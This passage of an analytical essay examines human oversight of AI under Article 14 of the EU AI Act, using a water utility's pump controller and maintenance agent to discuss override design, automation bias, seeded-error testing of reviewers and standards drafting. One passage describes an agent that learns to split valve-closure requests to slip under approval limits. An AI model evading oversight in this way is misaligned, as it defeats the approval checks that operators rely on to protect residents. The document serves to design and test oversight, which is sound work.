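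Even in the first column, the operator will be too late about 23% of the time if 330 seconds is an average and the total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. A requirement should therefore state how often the operator must succeed, for example in 99 cases out of 100, rather than an average time. Small organisational details can also use up the margin. If the utility relays the alarm by text message and that takes 40 seconds, the total rises to 370. Such a delay would belong in the draft's clause on notifications that the deployer implements.

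Second alarms are not rare either. The operator is busy for 240 seconds between the sounding of the alarm and the command. If alarms of all kinds arrive at random, twice an hour on average, the chance of another one in that time is

1 − e^(−2 × 240/3600) ≈ 12.5%,

or one in eight. The true figure is probably higher, because alarms cluster: a power cut can set off dozens at once.

Closer watching does not solve the problem. An operator who saw the fall immediately would save 90 seconds, but if diagnosis took twice as long, the total would still be 390 seconds. Making the alarm more sensitive saves a few seconds but produces more false alarms, so operators take each one less seriously. A second operator helps if the two alarms are unrelated, but not in a power cut.

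So the network needs to move to a safe state automatically. If the operator has given no command 270 seconds after the first sign, a timer starts opening the valve, which is fully open at 330 seconds. Like the pressure monitor, the timer needs its own equipment and sensor. The neighbouring district must also have enough pressure to spare, or opening the valve only moves the problem there.

The delay before the valve opens gives the operator time to cancel if the alarm is false, because opening the valve stirs up sediment and turns the tap water brown in two districts. If a needless opening did no harm, the utility should let the equipment act at once and notify the operator afterwards.

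The draft's clause on overload also covers conflicting demands. For example, a burst main requires lower pressure while the fire brigade two streets away needs more. An operator with three minutes to act should not have to work out from scratch which need comes first. The utility can rank such demands in advance.

Another clause covers reviewing who oversees what. If the network grows and alarms arrive four times an hour instead of two, the chance of a second alarm rises from one in eight to nearly one in four, even though nobody has changed the controller. Manheim and Homewood make the same point about a self-driving car whose safety relies on a passenger who can take over, an arrangement that fails once the car starts carrying children on their own.

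### When nobody could be fast enough

No operator can react in time to a pressure wave in the mains. The draft has a clause for cases like this, where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Manheim and Homewood give the example of controlling fuel injection in a car engine. In such systems, people set limits in advance, a device enforces them, and people review the results later. VDE's account of the provider's duties also includes constraints that the system cannot override.

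However, a provider might use infeasibility as an excuse, since it often chose the speed itself. Pumps that take a minute to change speed create no dangerous wave and raise electricity bills only slightly. An assessor who meets a claim of infeasibility should therefore ask whether a slower design would have given people time to act, and what drawbacks it would have had. The claim is much less convincing for a water pump than for fuel injection, where the engine would not run with a slower design.

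### Disregard, override, reverse, safe state

The draft lists four functions that let the overseer intervene, and its wording closely follows Article 14. An engineer has to build each one differently, even though they sound like synonyms.

To *disregard* an output is to leave it unused. This is simple if the controller only recommends pressures and the operator enters them. If the controller acts directly, there has to be a pause between its output and the pump's movement so that the operator can disregard the output.

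To *override* a system is to replace its decision with a person's. If the operator sets station 17 to 4.5 bar, the controller, which chooses new pressures every five minutes, will replace that setting at the next cycle unless it is designed to keep it. The override has to hold until a person releases it, and the screen has to show that it is active so that the next shift knows the pump is on a manual setting. An auditor can test this by overriding a pump and waiting six minutes.

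*Reversing* an output means undoing it after it has taken effect. The system has to store the earlier state and be able to return to it safely. A water pressure that was right at 4 p.m. may be wrong at 6 p.m., when half the district is watering its gardens. Reversing a command also doesn't necessarily reverse its consequences. The pump can return to its old setting in seconds, but groundwater that has already entered the pipe stays there until somebody flushes it out.

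The stop control makes the *transition to a safe state* by handing the pumps to their local regulators. The designer should decide whether it can stop optimisation at a single station as well as at all 60, because an operator will hesitate to stop it across the whole city to deal with one suspect pump.

### Supervising a system without being able to control it

An operator can supervise the network without being able to control it. If the override button sends its command through the same software that has frozen, an operator with an excellent screen can watch the pressure fall but cannot respond. Another operator may have a working means of control, such as a hard-wired stop, but lack the information needed to know when to use it.

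Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for technical and operational means that people apply before or during operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" to cover detecting failures, correcting them and creating incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent harm only if the person who notices a problem has some form of control. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification, as providing a framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for making automated AI systems controllable.

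Assessors should check both whether an operator can take control at any time (manual override) and whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has a separate check for each. The stop control in the water network passed the first check in the 30 trials, but those trials hardly tested the second.

Even with the right wiring, an operator can lack control because they lack authority, which Article 26 mentions alongside competence and training. If the night operator has to phone a manager before overriding the controller, and the call takes a minute, the total time for a single alarm rises from 330 to 390 seconds.

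### Two reviewers for remote biometric identification

Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Agencies in these fields are among the most obvious users of such systems, and a standard cannot restore the second check where the law has waived it.

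Where the rule does apply, it is unusually easy to turn into engineering requirements. The draft has clauses on technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications, on the review process and its interface, and on the reviewers' independence and competence. The software could withhold a match until two different people have confirmed it, and an auditor could test this by having one person try to confirm a match using two logins.

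Independence matters because of how errors combine. Suppose each reviewer fails to spot one wrong match in ten. If they judge separately, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict and simply adopts it half the time, both will miss

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055,

or about one in 18 (illustrative figures). Hiding the first verdict costs almost nothing. It does not make the two reviewers fully independent, though, because a blurred photograph misleads both of them.

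### Should a person approve every action?

AESIA's non-binding guideline distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards. For high-risk uses, the guideline usually recommends the first and advises against the second, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. In its example of an insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts every dose the system proposes.

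A doctor can approve each dose, but nobody could approve each of the water controller's 17,280 commands a day. AESIA admits that high volumes often make it impossible to approve every action, yet it still recommends doing so for high-risk uses "even if the volume of actions is high".

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets the law differently. It links approval within the decision process to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The paper classifies the effective oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act as a role on the loop, and argues that a person who can really monitor and intervene may protect people better than one who approves things perfunctorily. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since AESIA uses "human on the loop" for someone who becomes involved after the event, whereas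 the paper means someone who supervises a running process and can step in.

Only the paper's reading is workable for the pump controller. AESIA is still right about decisions that are infrequent, slow and hard to undo. For example, the utility could require a person's approval before the controller changes a whole district's pressure range, which might happen twice a week.

Two of AESIA's other recommendations are useful under either arrangement. The system should record both the action it proposed and the one the person took, and it should include a way to deactivate it immediately. The guideline pairs deactivation with a plan for keeping the service running. For physical systems, the Act's phrase, a halt "in a safe state", is better because it rules out cutting the power to 60 pumps, which "immediately" could allow.

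The German catalogue lists the international document, ISO/IEC 42105, as DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) and gave readers until 16 February 2026 to comment on the draft. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) names ISO/IEC 42105 among the documents meant to guide compliance testing. Because the document is guidance, it gives a European provider no presumption of conformity, but it can help a utility in a country without an AI law write its tender.

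### AI agents that act faster than people can follow

Unlike the pump controller, which repeats one kind of decision, the utility's maintenance agent takes many different steps, and each may change what the next should be. If it takes a step every two seconds, it will complete 120 more steps after an alarm in the 240 seconds the operator needs to issue a command.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent's behaviour may not be effective enough, and that people also need oversight that begins before the agent acts. If so, the paper concludes, Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent for this earlier oversight, while the deployer still has to assign competent people. The contents list of prEN 18229-3 includes a clause on biometric identification but no heading for agents, so their providers will have to apply the general clauses. According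 to a summary on Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so providers cannot avoid those clauses by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

Making the agent ask before every step would quickly take more time than a reviewer has. If the maintenance agent takes 2,000 steps a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours. In practice the person would start clicking "approve" without reading, and Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and routine among the ways human control fails. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 2,000 steps are harmful and a tired reviewer catches two of them. If the agent had to ask about only 20 steps, including eight of the harmful ones, a reviewer with time to think might catch seven. Asking less often would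 then prevent more harm, provided the 20 steps were chosen well.

Two harmful steps would still reach nobody, so the agent also needs fixed limits on its authority, like the valve service's limit of 50 homes. A fuller set of rules might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read sensor data, draft a repair plan | Free |
| Book a repair crew | Up to €2,000 a day; the control room can cancel until the crew leaves |
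| Close valves | Free while no more than 50 homes in total are without water |
| Close further valves | A named employee approves |
| Change the chlorine dose | No access |

The words "in total" are important because an agent could otherwise split a large request into smaller ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for results, may evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finished repairs might find that two requests to close valves, each affecting 40 homes, go through without the delay that one request for 80 would cause. A reward for speed would be enough to produce this behavior, without any intention to deceive. The valve service should therefore include homes that are already cut off in its count.

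The content of an approval request matters as much as the number of requests. An employee learns very little from "Close valve 2217?" but can judge a request that reads "Cuts off 62 homes for three hours, including one dialysis patient." Approving a plan with stated limits can also save time, because the agent then needs new approval only if it departs from the plan. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. The agent should wait if the repair is routine, but when a burst main is flooding a street, waiting may do more harm than acting, so the provider needs a time limit for the approval too.

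An agent has less need to ask before taking an action that can be reversed. The crew booking in the table is harmless as long as the control room can cancel it, so the agent can make it without asking. Actions in software are often even easier to reverse. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, maps Article 14 onto the agent's controls. A release gate, where a person decides whether the agent's work goes out, corresponds to the power to disregard or override, and an escape key and a rewind command correspond to the power to intervene. The handbook also includes a setting that lets a company disable the mode that bypasses permission checks.

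The release gate is the more important of these controls. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee an AI's changes to complex code in real time, since even the developers often don't understand what a change will affect. Tests at the gate can catch some of these effects before release. A rewind command is of little use after the released code has acted on physical equipment, for example by closing a valve.

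Stopping an agent also takes more thought than stopping a pump controller. If the operator halts the maintenance agent halfway through a job, a valve may be shut with no crew on the way, leaving 40 homes without water until somebody notices. A safe state for the agent would have to include a list, given to the operator, of everything it has started and not finished. The list should come from the records of the valve service and the scheduling platform rather than from the agent, which may be at fault. The operator should also be able to revoke the agent's login at those services, because that works even if the agent doesn't respond to a stop command.

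## Testing whether human overseers can do the job

An operator with enough time, a working override and the authority to use it may still accept a wrong decision. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting errors in an AI system's output, giving it to the people whose job is to check it, and counting how many errors they miss.

### Doctors, programmers and recruiters

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with serious errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the errors lowered the average score for diagnostic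 reasoning from 84.9% to 73.3%. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases without errors in the advice and 76.1% with them.

This is good evidence of automation bias, but the figures also suggest that the doctors caught many of the errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases (90.5%), its first choice must have been right in about 62% of the flawed ones to average about 76% overall. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors may never have seen the bad advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

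Whether overseers catch an error seems to depend heavily on how visible it is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect, which passed the checks. People readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem or because they misread the evidence of it. A pressure sensor frozen at 4 bar is also a silent defect, because 4 bar is a normal reading.

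Warning people about a system's faults may not help much either. In a 2023 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that people followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to follow any advice that seemed accurate. But real recruiters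 have similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews and workshops participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known earlier result, a 2023 study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

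Other results are more encouraging. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated its recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare call screeners overrode many wrong risk scores in real cases.

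The reviewers' motivation may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is a reason to test the people who will do the job, but the radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were experts too, so nobody can assume in advance that a particular group of overseers will or won't catch errors.

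### Green's objection to oversight rules

The most influential critique of oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. If Green is right, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, also warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability.

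In the water network, the provider could list the operator in the risk file as a protective measure against frozen sensors, even though nobody had checked whether operators notice when a sensor freezes.

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works before adopting it. The public must be able to review and approve the justification and evidence. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly proposes using human monitors only where they have proved effective for the case in question. Both proposals would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which oversight counts as a safeguard until an accident shows otherwise.

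*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats oversight as a task for an organisation, but keeps the individual overseer as one part of it. It distinguishes at least three layers. At the utility, the operator would provide *real-time* oversight by correcting single pressure settings. An engineer would provide *systemic* oversight by studying months of data, and might discover that sensors freeze mainly on hot evenings, a pattern no single operator would see. A *compliance* officer could then use the engineer's findings to require retraining. This partly answers Green's objection, because it doesn't depend on one person noticing everything, although the operator is still the only one of the three who can act within six minutes.

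A different reply is to state what an overseer needs in order to be effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this condition.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available actions. The July operator, who saw only "P17 reading not changing", may have lacked this.
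- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which is hard after ten dull hours on a night shift.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. If the utility pays operators a bonus for saving electricity, they have a reason to leave low pressures alone.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An operator who lacks any of them therefore does not deserve the blame, which is a useful defence against the blame-shifting that Green describes. Similarly, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that drone overseers whose decision support left them no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those with a choice.

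An auditor can't measure the four conditions directly, because they contain words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately left vague so that the conditions would suit many contexts. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the better basis for a requirement. The conditions are most useful when that evidence shows that oversight is failing, because they help a designer find out why.

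### Writing a seeded-error test into a standard

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as "the overseer has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs", or run an experiment to see whether overseers detect errors and override correctly. The checklist is cheaper, but the Pakistani doctors, with their 20 hours of training, would presumably have passed it.

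The experiment has to measure wrongful overrides as well as catches, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose the utility's maintenance agent submits 1,000 repair plans, of which 10 contain a serious error such as closing the wrong valve, and an employee reviews them all. The employee catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct plans (illustrative figures). The review then stops

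0.60 × 10 = 6 errors

and spoils

0.03 × 990 ≈ 30 good plans.

Without the employee there would have been 10 bad outcomes. Now there are 34, made up of four missed errors and 30 spoiled plans. Leaving aside the employee's wages, the review is worthwhile only if an average error does at least five times as much harm as a spoiled plan. That is probably true here, because a wrong valve can cut off 400 homes, while a spoiled plan usually delays a repair by a day. It's less obvious for loans, where a wrongly overturned approval hurts a good applicant.

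A clause that requires such a test might read (the figures are again illustrative):

> Before a new version of the agent goes into service, at least eight of the deployer's reviewers shall together judge 900 correct plans and 100 plans with planted errors, at their normal pace and with the normal procedure for rejecting a plan. They shall reject at least 69 of the faulty plans and at most 18 of the correct ones.

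The pass marks are stricter than 60% and 3% to allow for luck. A team whose true catch rate is 60% would reach 69 out of 100 only about 4% of the time, so a pass shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is higher. The limit of 18 wrongful overrides gives the same confidence that their true rate is below 3%. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, which is only roughly true when each reviewer makes many of them. A much smaller test would prove little, because six catches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

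The 60% figure should come from the risk analysis. If the provider's safety case is based on reviewers catching nine errors in ten and the test shows they catch six, four times as many errors will get through as the provider claimed. The standard should also set a minimum for each reviewer. If seven reviewers catch 75% of errors and an eighth catches 10%, the average is 67%, but the eighth still misses nine errors in ten.

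Choosing which errors to plant takes the most skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, visible failures and silent defects led to very different results, so a provider could pass easily by planting only obvious mistakes. The clause should require a stated mix of error types, with a separate catch rate for each. The mix should include omissions, such as a plan that doesn't mention a dialysis patient on the street. Some errors can come from replaying the agent's own past plans that went wrong.

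A realistic workload includes the effort of intervening and any competing demands, as well as the right number of plans per hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Sterz and colleagues note that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. If rejecting a plan in practice requires a two-page form, the test must include the form. The test for control-room operators, who respond to alarms, should also include the second alarm that upset the earlier time budget.

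The hardest condition to reproduce in a test is how rare errors are. In the clause above, one plan in ten is faulty, compared with one in a hundred in real work. People who see an error every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than people who see one a week. The doctors' trial had errors in half of its cases and the mammography study in 12 out of 40, so both may overstate how well people do in practice. But at the real rate, a test would need 10,000 plans to include 100 errors. At five minutes per review, that would take over 800 hours, compared with 83 hours for the test in the clause.

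Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. The utility could hide one faulty plan among every 100 real ones, as long as the software always stops the faulty plan from reaching the valve service. With 1,000 plans a quarter, this gives only ten results, too few for a pass mark but enough to notice if reviewers have almost stopped reading. Staff should know that these tests happen and agree how managers may use the results.

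The test needs repeating after an update because the new version may make mistakes that the reviewers haven't learned to spot. Langer and colleagues warn that such experiments may take too many resources, and they leave open how often to repeat them. At €60 an hour, the 83 hours cost about €5,000, and inventing 100 believable errors could easily cost more. A reasonable compromise is to run the full test after major updates or changes to the screen, and a smaller one after routine retraining.

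All this assumes that everyone agrees on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that in hiring there may be no agreed correct outcome, and that it is unclear whether the overseer has to accept the provider's idea of fairness. They think expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias in such cases. A seeded test can still cover the clearest cases. For example, testers could submit the same application twice with only the gender changed, and see whether the reviewer notices that the recommendation changes.

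### When the system is better than its overseer

Suppose an update halves the agent's errors, from 10 to 5 in 1,000 plans, and the reviewer's ability stays the same. The review now stops 3 errors and still spoils about 30 good plans. For the review to be worthwhile, an error would have to be ten times as harmful as a spoiled plan, rather than five. A reviewer of fixed ability therefore adds less as the system improves. In practice, the reviewer's ability may also fall, because people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right.

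*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Gaube and colleagues use the term synergy for when the two together do better than either alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Synergy requires a person to intervene on wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged.

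One way to get closer to this is to send people only the doubtful cases, much as the maintenance agent could ask about only its riskiest steps. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks this has proved more accurate than letting the person choose freely. Suppose a filter of this sort passes 50 of the 1,000 repair plans to the employee, including 8 of the 10 errors:

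| | Review of all plans | Review of all plans after the update | Review of 50 doubtful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 plans | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors stopped | 6 | 3 | about 5 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 2 | about 5 |
| Good plans spoiled | about 30 | about 30 | about 1 |

The filter saves 29 good plans but results in one fewer caught error. The two errors that never reach a person are ones the system was confident about, and a sensor that freezes at a normal value could easily produce such an error.

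People can also contribute information the system doesn't have. The operator may have heard that a contractor is digging next to station 17, or can phone a resident and ask about the colour of the water. Oversight that relies on such information can work even if the controller is better than any person at choosing pressures. Oversight can also work if people decide to stop using the controller altogether after a run of bad results. That decision requires good records more than quick judgement.

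Planting errors to test reviewers works less well when the system is far better than they are, because testers can plant only errors they understand. Passing the test shows that reviewers catch the mistakes a person would think of, but the system may make other kinds of mistakes, and nobody has known answers for those to score the reviewers against.

### Reviewers with AI assistance

AI tools can help a reviewer search for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

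These are impressive catch rates, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining tools adds those up too. If five tools each wrongly flag 3% of the correct repair plans, and do so independently, together they will flag

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%,

or about 140 of the 990 good plans. Somebody then has to work out which 10 or so of the 150 flagged plans are really wrong.

The choice of tool also matters. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. In the machine-learning papers, the two best reviewers each found 84.4% of the errors involving general issues, while two open-weight models designed to review such papers found less than 3% of the planted errors. Even a good model may check too little. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking financial drafts caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48%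 with three lookups and all of them with nine. It also checked more when it was told that errors were common. A requirement for AI-assisted review should therefore specify both the tool and how much checking it does.

An AI tool that flags errors is less useful if staff fail to correct them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to find mistakes in US food aid payments and counted how many jurisdictions would meet an accuracy target. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 met the target if the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, and 21 if it flagged all of them. The counts were the same when the simulation held the AI constant and varied how often staff successfully corrected a flagged error, from 60% to 100% of the time. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, at least 24 jurisdictions met the target in every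 variation. A standard could similarly require people to check a random sample of what the tool did not flag.

Assistance can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that set out a computer-using agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the old screen, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they felt surer of the agent's answer than they had with the old screen. A study this small is weak evidence, but it fits the warning in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that judges who know the AI is right most of the time are hard to help. The doctors' traffic light did improve their scores, perhaps because its ratings came from three other families of AI models. An agent that explains its own work may repeat its mistake in the explanation.

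AI assistance therefore moves part of the problem from the reviewer to the tool, where it is easier to measure. Testers can run thousands of planted errors through software overnight, at the real rate of one in a hundred, and repeat the test after every update without tiring a human reviewer. The reviewer and the tool still need a seeded-error test together, because the 400 homes depend on their combined catch rate.

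## Separating what should last from what must change

Some parts of a seeded-error test need updating far more often than others. The requirement that overseers catch a system's mistakes could stand for decades, and a pass mark such as 69 in 100 could stand for a few years, but the planted errors may be out of date as soon as the next version of the system makes different mistakes. A committee that puts all three in one clause must either revise the clause every few months or let reviewers practise on errors the system no longer makes.

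### What stability is worth, and what it costs

Suppose a laboratory spends €300,000 on a rig for testing pump controllers and tests 20 controllers a year. The rig adds €1,500 to the cost of testing each controller if the test stays the same for ten years, but €7,500 if the test changes after two years and the rig becomes useless.

Comparing results over time also requires a stable test. If operators catch 62 planted errors in 2027 and 74 in 2029, they have improved only if the two sets of errors were equally hard. An auditor who has checked the same clause at 50 companies has learned which records tend to be missing. The provider needs legal certainty because it chooses relays and sensors years before it sells the controller.

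Certifiers keep issuing certificates based on an old test after it has stopped finding the failures that matter. A standard can also lock in a design, because a maker with a better part than the prescribed one has to pay for extra proof and may not bother.

The underlying problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Before buying the controller, for example, the water utility can easily insist on keeping the local pump regulators, but it can't be sure it will need them. Ten years later it may learn that it needs them, after it has scrapped them and the technicians who understood them have retired.

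Law and standards also change more slowly than AI does. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If that continued while a committee spent three years on a standard, the tasks would become 512 times as long (nine doublings). The AI Act ran into this problem. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts how lawmakers built the Act around AI systems with particular uses, then had to add a second set of rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

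### The New Approach of 1985

European legislators faced a similar problem with ordinary products. The European Community used to write technical specifications into its laws, so governments had to agree on the details and then revise them as technology changed. In March 1985 a British minister called progress "disappointingly slow", according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W*, 1985). That January, the Commission of the European Communities had proposed a different method "in the interests of efficiency and speed".

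In May 1985, the member states' ministers adopted a resolution that became known as the New Approach (Council, 1985). It began the EU's practice of putting essential requirements in law and technical detail in standards. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that the essential requirements are meant to stay valid as technology advances, so these laws need no regular technical updates. Laws on cars, food and cosmetics still follow the old method and need such updates.

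The resolution called for the law to set essential requirements precise enough to enforce, and clear enough for certification bodies to apply even where no standard existed. Article 14 of the AI Act hardly meets the second condition. A certifier could not work out from the phrase "effectively overseen" whether a 30-second margin before contaminated water enters the pipes is enough.

The resolution also provided a way to remove a bad standard without changing the law. If a government or the Commission found a standard inadequate, a committee would give an urgent opinion, and the Commission could then have the standard withdrawn from the official list. A government could also take a dangerous product off the market despite its certificate, and cite a shortcoming in the standard as the reason.

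Two layers are too few for AI, because even a standard takes years to write. The details that go out of date fastest need to be in documents that can be replaced separately, such as annexes, sector profiles, test sets, official guidelines or codes like the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

### Technology-neutral wording

Meyers and colleagues distinguish three meanings of technological neutrality: that the law treats equivalent technologies alike, that it can survive technical change, and that it doesn't steer innovation. In practice all three lead to similar drafting advice, which is to define things by what they do and to specify results rather than methods.

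A 2002 EU telecommunications directive contained one definition that lasted and one that did not. It defined a communications network as a system for conveying signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information they carried, and this definition has since covered many new technologies. It defined a communications service as one that consisted wholly or mainly in conveying signals. Although this wording also seemed neutral, it fitted a telephone company better than a service such as Skype, which ran over other companies' networks. Internet telephony therefore avoided some of the duties that applied to ordinary calls, and the companies argued about this until a later directive removed the distinction.

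The hidden assumption was about who does what, and a drafter can easily make the same mistake with the pump controller. The stop clause begins "The control room shall have a stop control". If the utility later lets operators work from home with a tablet, a button in an empty room would satisfy the clause. The wording "The operator on duty shall have a stop control within reach" would last longer.

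The AI Act defines an AI system by its autonomy, possible adaptiveness and ability to infer outputs from inputs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that AI agents fit this definition, although the Act does not define "agent". The Act therefore applies to agents, but the definition does not specify how their providers should comply.

### The "state of the art" clause

A drafter can also tie a requirement to whatever counts as good practice at the time. Under Article 8 of the AI Act, for example, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements for them in a way that takes into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

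In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission defined the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and accepted as good practice. It does not necessarily include the latest research if that research is still experimental or immature.

Suppose that in 2028 most makers of pump controllers use a yellow warning to flag a frozen sensor, and that by 2032 most of them have the controller automatically compare each sensor with its neighbours. A maker that still offers only the warning in 2032 may no longer meet the requirement, even though its wording is the same. A method that one university published in 2031 would not yet count as common practice.

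The clause works well in fields where good practice is settled and changes slowly. For AI agents there may be no consolidated findings, because researchers are still studying one generation of agents when the next arrives. A provider could then argue that no state of the art exists and that the clause therefore requires nothing. A standard can prevent this by listing minimum measures in an annex and requiring the provider to use them or something demonstrably better.

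The clause can also conflict with the presumption of conformity. The Commission wants harmonised standards to reflect the state of the art, but a printed standard can reflect only what was state of the art in the year the committee finished it. A provider that follows a six-year-old cited standard still benefits from the presumption, even if its competitors now do much better. So the old practice usually remains good enough until someone revises the standard or withdraws its citation.

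### Dated and undated references

Standards often rely on other standards for definitions, test methods or log formats. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 99999:2027" (an invented number), means only the 2027 edition applies. An undated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 99999", means the latest edition applies, including any amendments. ISO and IEC require a date when a standard cites a particular clause, because the next edition may number its clauses differently.

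If a standard for pump controllers cites a log format without giving an edition date, and a new edition of the format adds a compulsory field, a controller can suddenly stop conforming even though its maker has changed nothing. A dated reference prevents this, but the standard gradually accumulates references to old editions. If a standard has ten dated references and each cited document changes every five years, an average of two references go out of date each year.

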